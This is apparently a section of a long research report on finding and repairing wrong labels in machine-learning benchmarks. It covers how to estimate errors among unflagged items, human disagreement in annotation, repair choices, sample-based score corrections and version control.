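The same study is relevant to audits in which a reviewer defends the key. When every model rejects a key, the defender has to argue against the consensus. Telling models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Showing them evidence against their answer changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. The evidence worked almost as well when the instruction was neutral. A defender is therefore likely to help more if given access to textbooks or papers than if only told to defend the key.

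### The items that nobody flagged

Checking only flagged items doesn't reveal how many errors a benchmark contains. These are the items most likely to be wrong, so their error rate is far higher than the whole benchmark's, and counting only their errors misses those in unflagged items.

A detector can miss many label errors even when only a small share of the questions it leaves unflagged are wrong. Land and Bikel's detector flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions it could analyse by giving them a positive score. GPT-5.4 judged 81% of these, about 710 questions, to be mislabelled or subjective. It gave the same verdict on only 3% of the 18,290 unflagged questions, but that adds about 550 more. The detector therefore missed more than 40% of the questions that GPT-5.4 judged mislabelled or subjective.

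Agreement among models can hide errors in the same way. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models look for a certain kind of loan condition in company filings. Separate models then read a sample of the filings in full and found such a condition in about one in twenty of those that all four models had labelled negative. All 16 errors in the sample came from rules that the four models shared, such as which part of the filing to read. Better or more varied models would not have fixed these errors, and disagreements among the four gave almost no warning of them.

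An audit can estimate the total number of wrong labels by also checking a random sample of the unflagged items. Yue and Vance's rule left 5,337 questions unflagged. If reviewers checked 300 of these at random and found 3 wrong labels, or 1%, the best estimate would be 53 wrong labels among the unflagged questions, with a 95% range of about 11 to 154. If they checked 1,000 and found 10, the range would narrow to about 26 to 98.

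Finding no errors in a sample doesn't rule out errors in the remaining questions. The medical audit covered the answer keys for the 552 questions that the models had missed or disagreed on, plus 60 others, and Claude faulted none of those 60. If they were a random sample of the 2,524 questions outside the 552, up to about 5% of the 2,524, or roughly 125, could still be faulty.

Comparing two independent searches takes less work but gives a less reliable estimate of the total number of wrong keys. MMLU-Redux found 85 wrong keys among the 5,406 questions, and the 12 models exposed 63, of which 34 were also on the MMLU-Redux list. If the MMLU-Redux experts checked all 5,406 questions, they caught 34 of the 63 errors that the models exposed, or 54%. If they caught the same share of the rest, their 85 errors are 54% of the total, which makes about 158 wrong keys, or 2.9% of the questions.

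The overlap between a list of errors found by experts and a list found by models can be used to estimate the total number of errors. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that an error on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But obvious errors are easier for both experts and models to find, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Only a careful check of randomly chosen items is likely to find the errors that both tend to overlook.

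Reviewers should also see the random sample mixed with flagged items, without knowing which is which, as they did in the ImageNet check. Otherwise, they may expect the unflagged labels to be right and check them less closely. They should judge each question before seeing the models' answers, because a reviewer who is unsure may accept them.

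## Is a disputed label always an error?

A disputed label is an error if nobody who understood the item would defend it. But informed people would defend many disputed labels, either because the item lacks the evidence to settle the question or because the question has more than one reasonable answer. How often labels are disputed depends on the task. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the most common of about 50 votes contradicts the official label less than 1% of the time. On sentence pairs that had already divided annotators, the most common of 100 votes contradicts the official label 25% to 32% of the time.

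### Three kinds of dispute

Some disputes come from carelessness. In natural language inference, annotators decide whether one statement follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled pairs of statements and explained each choice. In one pair, the first statement said that some people had made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuits' presence there, and the second said that the Jesuits' presence had helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "contradiction". One also chose "entailment", but the explanation was about a speaker who does not understand, which fits neither statement. At least a month later, all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected that explanation.

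In other disputes there is a right answer, but the item doesn't contain enough evidence to find it. The ImageNet photograph of a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper" is close to this case. Volkov and colleagues describe telling such species apart as notoriously difficult even for experts, so two experts could disagree about the photograph. Knowing where the photographer took it would show which of them was wrong.

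Two people can read the same comment carefully, understand the instructions and still disagree about whether it is offensive, because of their backgrounds or where they draw the line. No extra fact would settle the disagreement. People can also disagree about what a word means. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) gives the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

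### The case for one right answer

The same paper holds that a test set's labels should be reliably correct, and that careless labeling, unclear guidelines and legitimate disagreement can each prevent this. The best argument for this view is that if competent people split evenly on an item, half of them will lose the point whichever answer the key gives. The item then adds chance to the score without showing who is better at the task, so a benchmark maker should reword it or drop it.

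Disagreement can also be a sign of bad annotators, who are common. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested crowd workers on five easy examples, on which nearly everybody agrees, before letting them label sentence pairs. About 40% of the applicants failed. They later blocked 14% of workers for doing badly on similar examples, either in a training phase or hidden among the real ones.

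Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that even perfect annotators would disagree about some sentences. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Another sentence said that people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents". The task was the same, so the difference most likely came from the sentence.

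They also argue that stricter instructions can raise agreement without improving the labels. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital counted as evidence that she was located in the capital.

In the medical study, experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, and their overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 81% for the crowd. They sometimes marked a relation because they knew it to be true, even though the sentence didn't express it.

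### The case for keeping the disagreement

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave this position its usual name, human label variation, which means plausible differences between annotators, whether they come from ambiguity, uncertainty, opinion or several correct answers. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. On this view, a single answer key misstates the task. If 55 of 100 people find a comment offensive, marking it "offensive" in the key hides the other 45 judgments and treats the comment like one that offends everybody. Plank therefore asks dataset makers to publish each annotator's label, not just the majority label.

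Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025, and they call the habit of treating disagreement about labels as technical noise a "consensus trap".

But some votes are mistakes, and a vote count doesn't show which. Plank accepts this and treats attention slips as errors, not variation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate errors from variation. Their annotators gave 878 distinct labels to 500 sentence pairs, with 1,933 explanations. In a second round, the annotators judged all the explanations anonymously, including their own.

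On a second look, the annotators stood by 89% of their own explanations. They withdrew every explanation for 129 of the 878 labels (15%), so these labels count as errors. The other 749 labels average 1.5 per pair, so much of the variation remained. The paper also reports errors in 37.6% of pairs, but this higher figure seems to count every pair with a withdrawn explanation, since 129 wrong labels can affect at most 26% of the pairs.

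All the pairs came from a collection of items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so the error rate would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds of judgments to separately estimate how difficult each item is and how each annotator tends to differ from the others.

### Fifty votes on each photograph

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 votes on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10. Each participant sorted 200 photographs into the ten classes, and the team excluded participants who did badly on obvious photographs. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 votes per photograph.

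Only 0.8% of the official labels differ from the most common vote, and these are the ones Guo counted as wrong. Most of the human uncertainty is in about 30% of the photographs, often because they are only 32 pixels wide and some show borderline cases.

Scores look quite different when models are judged against the spread of people's votes. Peterson and colleagues used cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the answers people chose. Because people disagree about some photographs, even a perfect model would score above zero.

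| Network | Penalty against official labels | Penalty against votes | Against votes, after extra training on official labels | Against votes, after extra training on votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| ResNet (preact) | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| VGG | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

VGG does worst of the three networks on the official labels but better than the ResNet on the human votes. Shake-Shake, the most accurate of the eight networks in the study, was not among the three closest to the human votes. Extra training on the votes roughly halved the penalty, so much of it was avoidable and arose because the networks' predictions did not reflect human uncertainty.

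Training on the votes also improved ordinary accuracy. Networks trained from scratch on vote shares scored 84.5% on official CIFAR-10 labels, compared with 83.5% for networks trained on official labels for the same photographs. On less familiar pictures, such as an ibex that counts as a deer, the figures were 51.4% and 49.4%. If the minority votes had been pure noise, they would hardly have helped. The gain is small, though, and it is more direct evidence for training on votes than for testing against them.

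### A hundred votes on each sentence pair

Nie and colleagues' dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 votes for each of 4,645 items from three language-inference sets. From SNLI and MNLI, they chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. From αNLI, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for a short story, they used the whole development set.

The new voters' majority label differed from the official label on 25.0% of the SNLI pairs, 31.8% of the MNLI pairs and 10.6% of the αNLI items. Under the official label for one pair, a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new voters called the pair neutral.

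The changed pairs are only 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of MNLI's. Those shares would be somewhat higher if some of the labels that weren't rechecked were also wrong. But some of the changes are due to chance. Nie and colleagues had another 100 people vote on 200 pairs from each set, and the new majority matched the first group's on only 86% of the MNLI pairs. When people are split almost evenly, the majority can change from one group of 100 to another.

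The next table shows results for the MNLI pairs. The distance in the last column compares probabilities with vote shares, and lower is better.

| Predictor | Matches old majority | Matches new majority | Distance from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 67.4% | 63.5% | 0.311 |
| BERT-base | 59.9% | 55.9% | 0.306 |
| DistilBERT | 54.7% | 51.0% | 0.313 |
| Equal probability for every answer | – | – | 0.302 |
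| Another 100 people | 66% | 86% | 0.070 |

RoBERTa-large is clearly the most accurate of the three models, but all three are slightly further from the votes than a predictor that gives every answer the same probability. They are small models from 2020 or earlier, trained to pick one label, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

Accuracy also fell from about 90% on the ChaosNLI items where annotators agreed most to about 50% on those where they agreed least. Nie and colleagues question whether comparing models on the most disputed items is useful. Supporters of a single answer could take this as a reason to remove those items, which the next section discusses. Nie and colleagues recommend scoring models against the spread of votes.

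### Scoring one item three ways

One SNLI pair describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached. The statement to check is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. The official label is entailment, but 100 new votes split evenly between entailment and neutral.

Suppose two models give the following probabilities. The last column shows a predictor that treats all three answers alike.

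| | Model A | Model B | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 95% | 40% | 33.3% |
| Neutral | 4% | 55% | 33.3% |
| Contradiction | 1% | 5% | 33.3% |
| Scored by the official label | Right | Wrong | – |
| Scored by any answer with at least 30% of votes | Right | Right | – |
| Distance from the votes | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Under the official label, Model A gets credit for picking one of two equally popular answers. The 30% rule accepts both answers, similar to the rule in VQA v2, which accepts any answer that at least three of its ten annotators gave.

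Such a rule is simple and needs only the model's final answer, but the cut-off is arbitrary. The rule also gives full credit to a very overconfident model like Model A. If people's answers are so scattered that none reaches the cut-off, the rule marks every model wrong. Guo found that, even under VQA's rule, 77% of the questions that six models all missed had an official answer given by fewer than half of the ten people.

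The distance in the last row is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which Nie and colleagues also used. If p is the vote shares, q is the model's probabilities and m is the average of the two, then

KL(p‖m) = sum over the answers of p × ln(p/m)

distance = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

For Model B, m is 45% entailment, 52.5% neutral and 2.5% contradiction. The two KL terms are 0.028 and 0.013. Their average is 0.021, and the square root of that gives a distance of 0.14, where zero is a perfect match. Model A does worse than a model that gives every label equal probability, because it puts almost all its probability on one of two equally popular answers. This helps to explain how accurate models can do so badly on ChaosNLI.

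This method suits the offensiveness question better than the snake photograph. If most voters mistook the sidewinder for a Saharan horned viper, a model that identified it correctly would lose points. Careless votes also distort the target.

The result also depends on who votes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) compares choosing annotators to choosing people for a survey, and recommends first deciding which population the annotators should represent. Collecting many votes can be inexpensive. The 511,400 votes in CIFAR-10H cost about $3,900 in payments to workers, at $1.50 per participant.

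### Disagreement about language models' answers

People often disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better because they weigh accuracy, brevity and tone differently. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two collections of such judgments, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement on more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. The rest, more than a fifth of all examples, reflect differences of opinion. A benchmark with one official winner for each example marks a model wrong for agreeing with the minority. Automatic judges often have to name a single winner too, which causes the same problem.

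In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently rated each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An automatic judge matched the most common rating more often when three or four people had agreed than when only two had, with its score rising from 0.34 to 0.38 on a graded scale and from 0.755 to 0.80 for yes-or-no verdicts. These gains are small next to the rise from 0.47 to 0.69 in the corresponding human figure, though the paper describes judge performance as heavily correlated with human agreement.

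Larger models don't reliably match the spread of human opinion better than smaller ones. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) tested models that read images and text on content-moderation questions people had disagreed on. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model came closest to the human votes in four of six comparisons, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 matched or beat the 27-billion-parameter version in five of six.

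Evidence is mixed on whether language models could replace a crowd of people voting on a label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises recent work as finding that the spread of models' labels partly matches human disagreement, to a degree that varies by model. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models can reproduce emotion labels but not people's uncertainty about them.

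## How should a benchmark with wrong labels be repaired?

Maintainers who find a wrong label can correct the answer key, accept several answers, reword the question, delete the item or retire the whole benchmark, depending mostly on what is wrong. They also need to check items that models got right. If they look only at failures, they fix only the errors that lowered scores, and the new scores come out too high.

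### Choosing a repair

| Repair | Suits | Difficulty | Coverage | Old scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | A wrong key and a clear right answer | Same question | Unchanged | Recalculate from stored answers |
| Accept several answers | Several right answers | Easier | Unchanged | Recalculate from stored answers |
| Reword the question | Missing conditions | Easier or harder | Unchanged if the topic stays | Models must answer again |
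| Delete the item | No right answer, or none that experts can settle | Usually easier | Smaller, often unevenly | Recalculate on the remaining items |
| Retire the benchmark | Leaked answers or too many faults | – | Lost until a replacement exists | No direct comparison |

Correcting the answer key is the repair that changes a benchmark least. Epoch AI mostly took this approach with FrontierMath, correcting 135 problems and removing 12, and it kept the old version available.

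Accepting a second answer on a four-option question doubles the chance of a lucky guess, from 25% to 50%. Accepting any of eight labelled objects in a photograph makes a lucky guess eight times as likely as accepting only one. Volkov and colleagues therefore also tested models on ImageNet photographs cropped to show just one labelled object.

Rewording takes more judgement, because there is often more than one way to make a question and its grader agree. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on command-line tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how they repaired 28 of version 2.0's 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1. In one task, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. The repair added the rule to the instructions. Removing the test would also have fixed the mismatch,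 but it would have made the task easier. Some users proposed fixes that treated only the symptom, such as loosening a text pattern in the tests.

In *HLE-Verified*, experts made the smallest edits that would fix a question and marked it as unrepairable if a fix would change what it was meant to test.

Deleting items can change a score even if the remaining answers stay the same. Guo found no ImageNet object in 697 of the 5,464 ImageNet-Hard photographs that had a settled relabelling. The best of the 103 models scored 50.8% on those 697 and 62.5% on all 5,464, so removing them raised its score to 64.3% before any labels were corrected. In an earlier version of the analysis, Guo compared the corrected score on the smaller set with the original score on the larger one. About 1.7 points of the 2.7-point difference came from the deletion.

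Deletion can also narrow what a benchmark covers. The *HLE-Verified* team couldn't settle 28% of the exam's questions, many of them outside mathematics and science. The team released these as a separate set and noted what kind of specialist could settle each one.

An unanswerable question can still be useful if the benchmark gives credit for recognizing that it has no answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), about the medical calculation benchmark MedCalc-Bench, recommends adding an explicit option to abstain and giving credit for it when the answer cannot be computed. Requiring a number in such cases would teach a model the unsafe habit of answering anyway.

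Retiring a benchmark makes sense when models have memorised its answers, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the labels can help detect memorisation. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of tests in which a model picks the intended meaning of a word, points out that a model that had memorised the old labels would keep giving the old wrong answers. The model's accuracy should therefore fall on the items whose labels changed.

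### Repairs that can only raise scores

The quickest way to look for wrong labels is to review only the items a model failed. If a model scores 88% on 5,000 items, that leaves 600 to read. But this finds only false rejects, because the false accepts are among the 4,400 items the model passed. The corrections can therefore only raise the model's score.

Medical researchers call the same mistake discrepant resolution. Researchers who make it compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference test, retest only the samples on which the two disagree, and count the new test as right whenever the retest supports it. They never retest samples on which both tests make the same error, so the new test's apparent accuracy can only go up. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives this practice special attention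 in its account of inappropriate methods.

A developer who corrects a benchmark by checking only its own model's failures can raise that model's rank as well as its score. Each correction in its favor gives the model a point and takes one from any model that matched the old label. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reduced this problem by checking every question that any of several leading models had missed.

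Repairs that correct errors in both directions can raise some scores and lower others. After Neuhaus and Hein rechecked all of POPE, the models' recall generally rose and their precision fell. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, some repairs made tasks stricter by closing loopholes. Across 19 combinations of model and agent software, scores shifted by up to 12 points, but the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues found that most repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

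#### Adding answers or replacing them

Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways to measure how much the repair method matters. Lenient scoring accepted the original label and any class that the ReImageNet annotators had found in the photograph, which raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepted only the annotators' classes. On the 4,767 photographs with at least one such class, the same model's accuracy went from 64.3% to 65.3%, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.2 to +2.2 points.

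The model had been losing points for correct answers and gaining points for wrong ones in almost equal amounts. Strict scoring gave it credit for 26% of its original errors, adding about 9.3 points, and removed credit for 13% of its original successes, subtracting about 8.4. Lenient scoring on the same photographs would have added the 9.3 points and subtracted nothing, for a score of roughly 74%, which is much further from the strict score than the uncorrected 64.3% was.

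Lenient scoring is still useful when the original label might be right. Annotators can overlook an object, and keeping the old label prevents models from losing points for the annotators' mistake. But corrections can only raise a lenient score, so it is an upper estimate, and a maintainer who publishes it should publish the strict score too.

### Correcting a score from a sample

Maintainers can estimate a corrected score without relabelling the whole benchmark. They draw a random sample of items, have reviewers work out the true answers, and mark the model's answers again. For each sampled item they subtract the keyed mark, which the benchmark gave, from the true mark. A false reject counts as +1, a false accept as −1 and everything else as 0. Then

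corrected score = score on the whole benchmark + average difference in the sample

Suppose a model scores 88% on 5,000 items, and reviewers check 300 of them at random. They find 12 false rejects and 2 false accepts, which raises the score by (12 − 2)/300, or 3.3 points, to 91.3%. If they had checked only the model's failures in the sample, they would have missed the 2 false accepts and added 4 points.

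The uncertainty comes from how much the differences vary:

variance = 14/300 − (10/300)² = 0.0456

standard error = √(0.0456/300) = 0.0123

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of 3.3 points, or roughly 0.9 to 5.7. The correction is very likely positive, but its size is uncertain because it is based on just 14 items. To narrow the interval to one point either way, reviewers would have to check about 1,750 items.

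False accepts can be harder or easier to find than false rejects. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of how to correct statistics based on a language model's labels, describes a set of postings in which the model missed 55% of the cases of interest. A random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 of these misses, and the precision of the correction depends on them. In that study's application, removing the misses removed all of the bias, while removing the false alarms removed none. A benchmark audit that found only one kind of error could likewise miss the important one.

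#### Prediction-powered inference

The sample-based correction is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for combining many predictions with a few reliable measurements. Here the predictions are the marks based on the answer key, and the measurements are the reviewers' marks. The method averages the predictions over all items, uses the measured items to estimate the error in that average, and subtracts it. Survey statisticians already used the same formula for averages and call it the difference estimator.

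For a score that should also hold for new items of the same kind, the interval has a second term:

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences/n + variance of the keyed marks/N)

n is the number of audited items, and N is the number of items with only a keyed mark. In the example, the second term is small, and the interval widens from ±2.4 points to about ±2.6.

Using the answer key is usually better than ignoring it. If the maintainers ignored the marks based on the key and reported the model's accuracy on the 300 checked items alone, they would still get 91.3%, but with an interval of 3.2 points either way. They would have to check about 520 items to match the precision they get by combining 300 checked items with the key.

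*PPI++* (2023) points out that when the predictions, here the key's marks, are inaccurate, the original method can give wider intervals than the measured items alone. For a model with a true accuracy of 91%, this happens once the key marks more than about 8% of items wrongly. *PPI++* fixes the problem by giving the predictions a weight, chosen from the data, that shrinks when they are inaccurate.

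According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), prediction-powered inference stays valid however bad the predictions are, as long as they don't depend on the data used for the correction. So if a benchmark's maintainers fix the key on 300 audited items, they need a new random sample to measure the errors that remain, because they would find none in the audited items.

#### Sampling the suspicious items more often

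Reviewers may want to check a larger share of the items that a detector flagged. This won't bias the estimate if they weight each checked item by the number of items it stands for. For example, if a detector flags 500 of 5,000 items and reviewers check 150 flagged and 150 unflagged ones, each checked item stands for about 3.3 items in the flagged group and 30 in the unflagged group.

| | Items | Checked | False rejects | False accepts | Average difference | Estimated net change |
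|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 150 | 24 | 3 | +14% | +70 items |
| Unflagged | 4,500 | 150 | 2 | 1 | +0.7% | +30 items |

The net change is 100 items, so the correction is +2.0 points. Averaging all 300 checked items without weights would have given +7.3 points, because the flagged items make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the benchmark.

The interval is about 2.1 points either way, and nine tenths of the variance comes from the unflagged items, where reviewers found only three errors. Checking about 70 flagged and 230 unflagged items would therefore give a better estimate of the score. Checking mostly flagged items is better for finding as many errors as possible.

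*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) automates this division of effort with a method called ATLAS, which groups items by recorded label and, where possible, by source. It checks more items from groups that are large or whose errors are hard to predict, then weights the results to keep its estimate of the share of wrong labels unbiased. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, ATLAS typically needed 603 checks to estimate that share to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021.

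This guarantee lets auditors stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals, like those in the examples above, assume a sample size fixed beforehand. If auditors instead keep checking until the result looks precise, an ordinary interval will miss the true value more often than it should.

#### Checking whether the repair worked

Checking a random sample of items after a repair shows roughly how many errors the maintainers missed. *SALUS* (2026) did this for BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark. It used AI agents to check every item, and measured the agents' mistakes on 200 random items checked by hand. After correcting for those mistakes, it estimated that about 39% of the items in an earlier version of the development set had annotation errors, compared with 37% (95% interval 30% to 43%) in the version that BIRD's maintainers updated in November 2025. If the agents and the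 human checkers applied the right standard, the update fixed few of the errors.

### Who should decide?

Experts are the best judges of hard questions, but they are expensive and also make mistakes. Crowd workers are cheaper, and a majority vote removes many of their random mistakes but not the ones most of them share. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for closely related categories such as similar species, one expert's label was more accurate than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

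Language models are good at flagging suspect labels but not reliable enough to decide alone whether those labels are wrong. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge ImageNet labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On random photographs, 68% of the labels that both rejected were wrong, and these made up 47% of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, this method found only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that a human volunteer had found.

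Buchanan and colleagues had the same experience with coding agents. Their audit tool flagged about 35 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired. The tool had helped to choose those 28, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy. In a further test, people reviewed all 34 tasks from another collection. They confirmed 12 of the tool's 14 flags and found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer in a biology benchmark.

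The most convincing arrangements combine AI agents with human review. For Terminal-Bench, one agent gathers evidence about a task, another proposes a diagnosis and a repair, and a third challenges the diagnosis. Software then runs the known correct solution to check that it still passes. A human maintainer makes the final decision, and the agents don't have permission to change the benchmark.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* used models to flag suspicious labels and people to judge them independently. Two matching judgements out of three decided each case. Fixing this rule in advance prevented anyone from choosing the standard after seeing which models it helped.

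#### A key that favours the model that repaired it

If a model helps to write the new key, the key may contain some of its mistakes, and the model then gets credit for them. Suppose reviewers can't settle 20 of 1,000 items and accept Model A's suggestion on all 20. If half of those suggestions are wrong, Model A gains one unearned percentage point. A related model that makes 7 of the same 10 mistakes gains 0.7 points, while an unrelated model that makes 2 of them gains 0.2. Model A's score therefore rises by 0.8 points relative to the unrelated model's, which is enough to reorder models at the top of many leaderboards.

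Guo's results suggest an effect of about this size. Three of the 103 models had proposed the alternative classes that the AI judges chose from. Under lenient scoring, these three gained an average of 9.6 points, compared with 8.7 for other top models. The image–text models also gained 8.2 points, relative to what their ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted, on the half of ImageNet-Hard that AI judges had corrected with an image–text model's help. This was twice their gain on the half that people had corrected, but the two halves contain different kinds of picture, which may explain part of the difference.

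The evidence from Terminal-Bench 2.1 is mixed. Buchanan and colleagues ran their audit tool with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On the repaired benchmark, Claude in Anthropic's agent software rose three places and scored over 7 points above the general trend, which fits the pattern, but GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's software scored below the trend.

The most direct way to keep models' suggestions from swaying reviewers is to hide them. When Guo hid the suggestions from AI judges on about 150 photographs, the share of labels the judges rejected fell from 38% to 35%, and their precision rose from 0.88 to 0.90. The effect was small, but people who are tired or unsure may rely on suggestions more heavily than AI judges do.

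*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* also suggests a second review in which suspicious labels aren't highlighted. Another reviewer can defend the old answer key, ideally using textbooks or papers. Maintainers can also publish every model's score with and without the items on which a model's suggestion became the new answer. If the order changes, the ranking depends on those items.

### Versions and change logs

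Scores from before and after a change to a benchmark's answer key may not be comparable. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer, puts each correction in a new release and never edits an existing one. Each release has its own record of the exact tasks, code and system images, and results are comparable only within one release.

A benchmark's version number should show whether its scores have changed. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a large benchmark of text representations that numbers its versions by a software convention. Major versions break compatibility with old code, minor versions add tasks without affecting existing results, and patch versions fix bugs or documentation. But fixing a bug in a grader can change scores, possibly by a lot, and the fix would count as only a patch under this convention.

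*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, has a clearer system. Its release table lists every change and shows which ones altered the scoring. A score can be compared only with scores from the same version or from later versions that only added models. When its makers corrected the answer to a question about acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline, they regraded the stored answers without rerunning any models. Earlier, when they turned nine other questions into forced choices, they reran every model on those questions because the stored answers were to the original versions.

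Stored answers are therefore worth keeping, especially since developers withdraw old models. Without them, nobody can place a withdrawn model on the corrected scale.

#### Regrading can introduce new errors

Regrading old answers is a new measurement that can also go wrong. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) regraded saved conversations from τ²-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. Three changes to the grading software had very different effects.

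| Change | What the release notes disclosed | Effect of regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes to banking tasks | Scores not comparable | No pass became a fail, but one model moved from 9th to a tie for 5th |
| New criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks | The fixes, without a warning about comparability | 77 of 800 verdicts changed, in both directions, and two models swapped places |
| Fault in the regrading of some telecom files | Nothing | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, with no error |

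In the telecom case, the software misread how the four files had been recorded and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools. Maintainers can catch errors like these before applying a new key by regrading a few old runs with the old key and checking that the scores match the recorded ones. Liu also recommends publishing a list of every verdict that changed.

Maintainers don't always correct published scores, even when they accept that the scores are wrong. Liu found that a public leaderboard called HAL had recorded about half of one agent's airline conversations as failures because the grader never ran on them. Grading them raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the affected tasks. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and added a note saying the scores are a lower bound, but left the scores unchanged.

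#### Reports from users

Public error reports are a cheap source of corrections. *Humanity's Last Exam* paid for them through a bounty scheme. The reasoning benchmark *GIM* (2026) uses a public issue tracker, with a private contact for reports that shouldn't be published, and plans to correct confirmed errors in later releases and recalculate the leaderboard. Terminal-Bench 2.0 was checked extensively before release, yet within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks.

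User reports of wrong labels have the same bias as checking only failures, because people complain when a correct answer is marked wrong but hardly ever when a wrong answer is marked correct. A bounty scheme could counter this by paying the same for both kinds of report and by randomly checking items that nobody has reported.

Some items also become wrong after release. In 43% of the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, an outside software package, website or online service had changed since the task was written. Medical and legal answers also go out of date, as the rheumatic fever question did. Checking before release cannot prevent this, so such benchmarks need regular rechecks for as long as people use them.

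### Copies that never get the fix

Corrections to a benchmark often don't reach other benchmarks that reuse its questions. Land and Bikel found copies of GSM8K's errors in later benchmarks, and repairing GSM8K does not fix those copies. The makers of those benchmarks may not know about the correction, and they may have reworded the questions so much that a search for the original text finds nothing.

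Fixes would be much easier to pass on to derived benchmarks if those benchmarks recorded where each item came from. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a digest for each task, a short code computed from the task's contents. The maker of a derived benchmark could store each source item's digest and compare it with the latest release to see which items had changed. The same record would help anyone who trains models on a benchmark's questions. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* found that wrong labels in MedCalc-Bench affected models trained against them, and correcting the benchmark afterwards doesn't change those models.
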